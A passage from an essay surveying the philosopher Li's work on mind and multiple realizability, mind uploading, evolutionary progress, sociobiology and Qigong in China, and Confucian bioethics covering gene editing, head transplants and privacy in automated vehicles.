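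In the second round, the reviewer who had liked the first version praised the paper's clarity but was "totally unimpressed" by the argument, and again recommended the work of the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. The authors admitted that they were not experts on Deacon and added a discussion of his theory. They also wrote that humans have no symbol grounding problem, because their symbols obviously have meanings.

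This was a poor defence. It is obvious that our words have meaning, but not how they get it, and a theory based on natural selection has to explain that too. Another reviewer asked for more critical comment on the theories in the paper. The authors replied that they had commented on most of them and asked the reviewer for details.

### What a mind can be made of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a particular type of mental state is its role in a system, not its internal constitution. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam concluded from this that very different physical systems could have the same mental states, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Strong artificial life rests on a corresponding idea about life.

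In *Exploration of the Possibility of Multiple Realizability Under the Theory of Psychological Constraints*, Yang Yu and Li (2025) argue against a strong form of multiple realizability. They begin by asking whether we could be made of Swiss cheese, then separate several versions of the thesis. On the weak version, at least some creatures that differ from us physically could have humanlike minds. They reject the "standard" version, which allows an unlimited number of physical forms.

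Defenders of multiple realizability cite an experiment in which researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eye reached the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could still tell visual patterns apart. Defenders also point to distantly related species that evolved similar abilities independently. Both findings concern only brains made of living cells.

Yang and Li take their reply from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro. A mousetrap can take many forms because its job is simple, but a mind has to satisfy many conditions at once. Thick nerve fibres, for instance, carry signals faster than thin ones, but they take up room and use energy. Human nerve fibres can be thin because a fatty insulation called myelin can speed up signals by a factor of almost 60.

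Wiring sets another limit. If every fibre in a brain had to connect to every other, *n* fibres would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. A hundred fibres would need 4,950 and two hundred 19,900, so the brain would soon become impossibly large as fibres were added.

Yang and Li also argue that evolution and the body impose limits, citing evidence that posture and movement affect thought and memory. They conclude that humanlike minds can exist in only a few physical forms, but they accept the weak version of the thesis and admit that later evidence could prove them wrong.

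Their argument is stronger for animals than for machines. Electronic circuits do not need myelin, and although the accidents of evolution help explain why our minds took the form they did, they do not show that engineers could not build a mind in another form. Still, this position is far from Li's view in 2001 that the material hardly mattered.

### Uploading a mind

In a 2025 article with Xia Yonghong, Li applies the question to the hope of living forever by moving one's mind into a machine. One method, brain simulation, would run a model of a person's brain on a computer. The other, brain replacement, would swap the brain's parts for artificial ones, perhaps neuron by neuron. Either method could make someone immortal only if the resulting mind were conscious and still the same person.

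Li and Xia connect the two methods with two kinds of functionalism. Role functionalists hold that to be in pain is to be in some state or other that plays pain's causal role, for example by making you pull your hand out of a fire. Realizer functionalists identify pain with the physical state that plays this role in a particular kind of creature.

Simulation presupposes role functionalism, because the computer would share the brain's organisation but not its physical states. It also presupposes what the authors call "ultra-role-functionalism" about identity, presumably the view that a person is also a role, which anything with the right organisation could fill. The obvious difficulty is that a computer could run two simulations of your brain, and each would have an equal claim to be you, though they would be two different people.

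Replacement presupposes realizer functionalism. The artificial parts would do the neurons' physical work, taking signals from surrounding cells and passing them on. If the change were gradual, the same brain would also continue throughout, which makes it easier to believe that the same person survives. The article's subtitle, "from role functionalism to realizer functionalism", suggests that Li and Xia think replacement has the better chance.

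If pain is a physical state of neurons, however, replacing the neurons replaces that state, and the new state might not feel like anything. *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism* (2026) tests the idea with the reverse case, in which biological neurons gradually replace the parts of a silicon system. It argues that preserving the functional organisation guarantees less than optimists about uploading suppose.

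Li's article with Yang raises a further problem for replacement. If humanlike minds can exist in only a few physical forms, someone would have to show that a brain of artificial neurons is one of them.

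## Evolution, science in China and Confucian bioethics

Li uses evolution to explain how symbols might get their meaning and why humanlike minds may take only a few forms. He has also written about evolution itself, mainly to defend the unfashionable idea that it brings progress.

### Does evolution make progress?

Darwin reminded himself in a marginal note to avoid the words "higher" and "lower", according to *The Modern Synthesis and “Progress” in Evolution* (2024). Most experts now think that evolutionary progress "has been thoroughly debunked", in the words of Desmond's *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*, which argues against them. The best-known debunker was the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, though early in his career he had thought improvement central to the history of life.

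In a 2019 article, Li criticises seven of Gould's arguments. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, two of them are that belief in progress comes from human arrogance and that it is anthropocentric. Both are fairly easy to answer, because a belief can have a bad motive and still be true, and progress can be measured by a standard that does not mention human beings, such as complexity.

Gould had a better argument in his 1996 book *Full House*, where he compared the history of life to a drunkard's walk. A drunkard staggers beside a wall, each step equally likely to be towards it or away from it, and bounces back whenever he hits it. On average he will be about 8 steps from the wall after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. Life started close to such a wall, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own. Random change would eventually produce a few very complex creatures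 while most stayed simple, and most living things are still bacteria. Selection can also favour simplicity, as it did with the parasites in Tierra.

Li begins from the common belief that life has gone from simple to complex, from single to diverse and from lower to higher. Someone who holds this belief can accept that the drunkard's walk explains the first two changes, because they happened regardless of their cause. The change from lower to higher is harder to defend. De Cesare (2026), in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, defines progress as change towards the better, and neither end of the drunkard's walk is better than the other.

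Desmond gives the most useful reply, arguing that when environments vary, natural selection itself leads life to spread out and exploit a wider range of them, so the trend is not just chance. This still does not show that the later forms are better. De Cesare tries to supply a standard with "organic value", which would let us speak of improvements in living beings without judging them by human interests. Li needs something like it to defend the claim that the trend is progress.

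Li's 2026 article is about George Williams, an American biologist who attacked the idea of evolutionary progress in 1966. Li thinks later theorists have answered most of Williams's points, but not the one about specialisation. It is hard to count a more specialised organism as more advanced, because specialising in one function usually means losing something elsewhere. In the subtitle, Li offers an answer "from an individual life history perspective", which presumably means weighing gains and losses over an organism's whole life. That would be better than comparing single organs, but it needs a common measure, and if the measure is the number of surviving offspring, bacteria will count as more advanced than elephants.

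Li also wrote an essay in 2009 setting out the main principles of Ernst Mayr's philosophy. Mayr, who helped create the modern theory of evolution by joining Darwin's ideas to genetics, wanted a new philosophy of biology that would draw on both biology and physics but be free of the influence of traditional philosophy of science. Li had already discussed many of the same questions in *Philosophy of Life Science*, where he explains why biological theories lack laws and looks for a way beyond the dispute between reduction and emergence.

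### Sociobiology and the Qigong fever

Gould was also among the American critics of sociobiology, which Edward O. Wilson launched with a book in 1975. They accused Wilson of giving scientific support to existing inequalities. Li's 2003 article with Hong Fan is about what happened to the theory in China. (Beijing Normal University gives the co-author's surname as Hong, but IsisCB, a bibliography of the history of science, gives it as Fan.)

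In "Science as Ideology," Li and a co-author found that sociobiology caused less disturbance in China than in America but had a significant impact among Chinese academics. They argue that its spread was more than a scientific event because its fate depended on changes in Chinese society from the start. The subtitle puts "rejection" before "reception," which makes sense because orthodox Marxists held that social relations form human nature. A theory that traced much of human nature to genes would have faced political objections as well as scientific ones.

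Zhang (2015), a later scholar at Li's university, gives a different account in *How Can Chinese Science Popularization Developed with Debates*, saying that Chinese academics kept silent throughout the international debate over sociobiology. He attributes their silence to differences in culture, history and daily life, and sees the debate as a continuation of the West's nineteenth-century debates about evolution. The two accounts may be compatible, since scholars can take up a theory without joining a foreign argument about it. But if Li and Hong are right, culture alone doesn't explain the Chinese response, because politics changed much faster than culture in those years.

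Li's 2015 article with Fu Zheng describes a dispute over Qigong and extrasensory perception, which self-styled "grandmasters" taught to millions of people across China from 1979 to 1999. The craze began after a Sichuan newspaper reported that a boy could read with his ears, and it ended around the time the government banned Falun Gong, a movement that had grown out of it.

Li and Fu report that supporters made three claims: extrasensory perception exists, people can develop it through Qigong training, and the study of it is a science. Opponents rejected these claims. The three are distinct, because researchers can study a false claim scientifically, and breathing exercises might do people good without giving them unusual powers. The decisive question was whether anyone could show the powers under conditions that ruled out trickery.

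As a historian of this dispute, Li knew the arguments at first hand, but he had also taken a side. In 1999, the year it ended, he edited a book called *Advocating Science and Exploding Superstition*.

### Dignity in Confucian terms

Li has written on bioethics since at least 2005, when he published on human cloning. In 2006 he published on the Korean stem-cell researcher Hwang Woo-suk. His first listed paper on human dignity appeared in 2008, four years before his Dutch grant on the subject.

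The later papers, most of them with Yaming Li, derive dignity from Confucian ideas. Confucian ethics has no such term, as the authors admit, so they have to do some reconstruction. They start from the belief that human beings are the most precious creatures in the world, and from two basic principles. *Ren* (仁) is humaneness or benevolence, a concern for others that begins with one's own family. *Li* (礼), a different word from the surname Li, is propriety, meaning the rites, customs and rules of conduct through which people express that concern.

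Everyone is born with the potential to live by these principles, and this gives everyone an equal "universal dignity". People earn "personal dignity" by turning that potential into actual virtue. The legendary sage-kings Yao and Shun had a great deal of it, and the tyrant Jie had very little. Because personal dignity comes in degrees, it could become an excuse for treating bad people as worthless, but universal dignity guards against this.

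The 2017 paper applies these ideas to death. According to *How Does Confucianism Influence Health Behaviors, Health Outcomes and Medical Decisions*, people may refuse technology that merely prolongs life, but may not decide on their own to end their lives, because they have duties to family and society. The 2018 paper examines whether biotechnologies involving embryos and genetic enhancement violate the dignity of birth, and argues that enhancement is permissible in some contexts but not others.

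### Designing a child's genes

Li and Xin Zhang worked out the most detailed case in *Should Parents Design Their Children's Genome* (2019), where they ask whether parents may edit an embryo's genes to choose their child's traits. They assume that the technique has become safe, which leaves only the moral question.

Opponents say parents would be deciding their child's future, turning children into products, playing God, and encouraging prejudice against people without the favoured traits. Supporters appeal to parents' freedom and the child's well-being, and warn that a ban would drive the practice underground. Li and Zhang find a counterargument to each of these arguments. They conclude that neither side has refuted the other, though they give the opponents a modest edge.

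The best exchange compares gene editing with education. Supporters ask why choosing genes is different, since parents already shape their children's futures by choosing schools. Opponents answer that children have a growing say in their education but none in the editing of their genes. Supporters reply that genes alone do not determine how a child turns out, because environment and chance matter too. This reply also weakens the case for editing, because the less an edit determines, the less reason parents have to make it.

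Li and Zhang then turn to Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher who thinks children are gifts whom parents should accept as they come. Sandel does not think it matters who gives them. Ruiping Fan, a philosopher at City University of Hong Kong, thinks it matters a great deal, and Li and Zhang adopt most of his Confucian answer:

1. Children are gifts from the family's ancestors.
2. Parents who receive them have a duty to the ancestors to continue the family line, and a duty to the children to raise them.
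3. The ancestors give a child's potential to become good, not a finished good person.
4. They give it so that the family will continue and prosper.
5. Parents may therefore edit a child's genes if this serves the family's prosperity and integrity, but not if it harms them.

Sandel's premise now leads to a different conclusion, because parents can improve a gift that has a purpose. Fan would let them raise a child's IQ, since a clever child is more likely to make the family prosper. He would not let them change the child's skin from yellow to white, because that would set the child apart from its ancestors.

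Li and Zhang disagree with him about skin and hair. They think the only reason it might be wrong to change the colour of either is that it breaks with custom, and customs change. Many students in China's big cities now dye their hair, and no one condemns them. Li and Zhang also repeat a test from Li's work with Yaming Li, under which parents may make an edit that raises both the child's potential for personal dignity and the family's potential for prosperity, but not one that lowers both.

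The Confucian premises only partly support this verdict. The test does not settle cases where an edit would raise one potential and lower the other, for example by making a child both richer and more ruthless. Allowing parents to design a child for the family's prosperity also starts to make the child look like a product, which was one of the original objections. Putting the child's potential for virtue first would solve both problems, but Li and Zhang do not rank the two potentials.

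The comparison with hair dye is also weak, because students choose the dye and can let it grow out, while a child doesn't choose an edited skin colour and can't easily undo it. Opponents pointed to the same difference in the argument about education. Appealing to changing customs is also risky, because prejudice may change them. If enough parents came to prefer pale skin out of prejudice, the edit would become acceptable.

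Li and Zhang's approach allows more than therapeutic editing, since it also allows editing to raise a healthy child's IQ. However, one review, *Ethical Perspectives of Therapeutic Human Genome Editing From Multiple and Diverse Viewpoints*, describes their approach as allowing therapeutic editing.

Li and Yaming Li took a firmer position in their 2026 article on enhancement. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, report that Li and Li approve of curing disease and of strengthening central human capacities such as intelligence and emotional connectedness, but reject changes that would alter what it means to be human, such as giving people wings or fur.

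This avoids relying on custom but needs another premise. Someone with wings could still be benevolent and respect the rites, so the potential for virtue does not rule wings out. Li and Li rule them out by adding that dignity requires us to live within a nature that Heaven has given us. Cherry and Fan present the article as an example of regional ethics, which need not persuade people everywhere. That is a reasonable defence of the premise about Heaven, but it makes the argument less useful as a reply to Sandel, who does not share that premise.

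### Head transplants

Li's 2022 article opposes head transplantation, the proposal to join one person's head to another's body. He argues from the preciousness of human life and from the Confucian concepts of *ren* and *li*. Part of his case depends on the technology still being underdeveloped, and that part weakens as surgery improves.

Bian and Fan (2021), in *Who Would the Person Be after a Head Transplant*, raise a Confucian objection to head transplants that would apply even if the operation went perfectly. They understand human life as an activity of *qi*, or vital energy, and think that family relations are part of who a person is. They conclude that the patient who woke up would be a new person, neither the one who gave the head nor the one who gave the body.

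Confucian premises can also support the opposite conclusion. Tradition tells children not to damage the body their parents gave them, which seems to count against drastic surgery. But *Family-Based Consent and Motivation for Cadaveric Organ Donation in China* argues that this rule forbids only illegitimate risks, and that donating organs to help others is not one of them. The same reasoning might apply to donating a body to save a dying patient. Li's verdict is sensible while the operation would probably kill the patient, but concern for the patient's life is enough to support it without Confucian premises.

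### Automated vehicles and privacy

Li applied Confucian ethics to self-driving cars in a chapter for *Chinese Ethical and Legal Perspectives on Automated Vehicles* (2025), which Fan edited with the legal scholar Chunyan Ding. Li may have had co-authors, since PhilPeople, which lists the chapter under his name, often leaves them out, and the book's table of contents doesn't include chapter authors.

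The chapter compares Western theories of privacy with Confucianism. Li is concerned that automated vehicles collect personal information, driving habits, routes and even behavioural cues. They store these temporarily to drive safely, but the accumulated data create security risks. Deleting everything immediately is not a simple solution, because the car needs some of the data to protect the people inside it.

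Western philosophers usually explain privacy either as control over information about oneself or as a limit on other people's access to it. Both accounts start from the individual. A Confucian account could start from the family, since Confucius approved of a father and son who concealed each other's wrongdoing. It might strongly protect a family's travel records from a car company but do little to protect a teenager's records from their parents.

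Confucian premises do not lead to a single policy on automated vehicles either. Another chapter in the book argues, as its title says, that the vehicles must have a steering wheel so that drivers can protect their families. *Algorithmic Morality and Moral Decision Making for Automated Vehicles*, also in the book, makes a stricter Confucian proposal to keep driverless vehicles on closed roads built for them.
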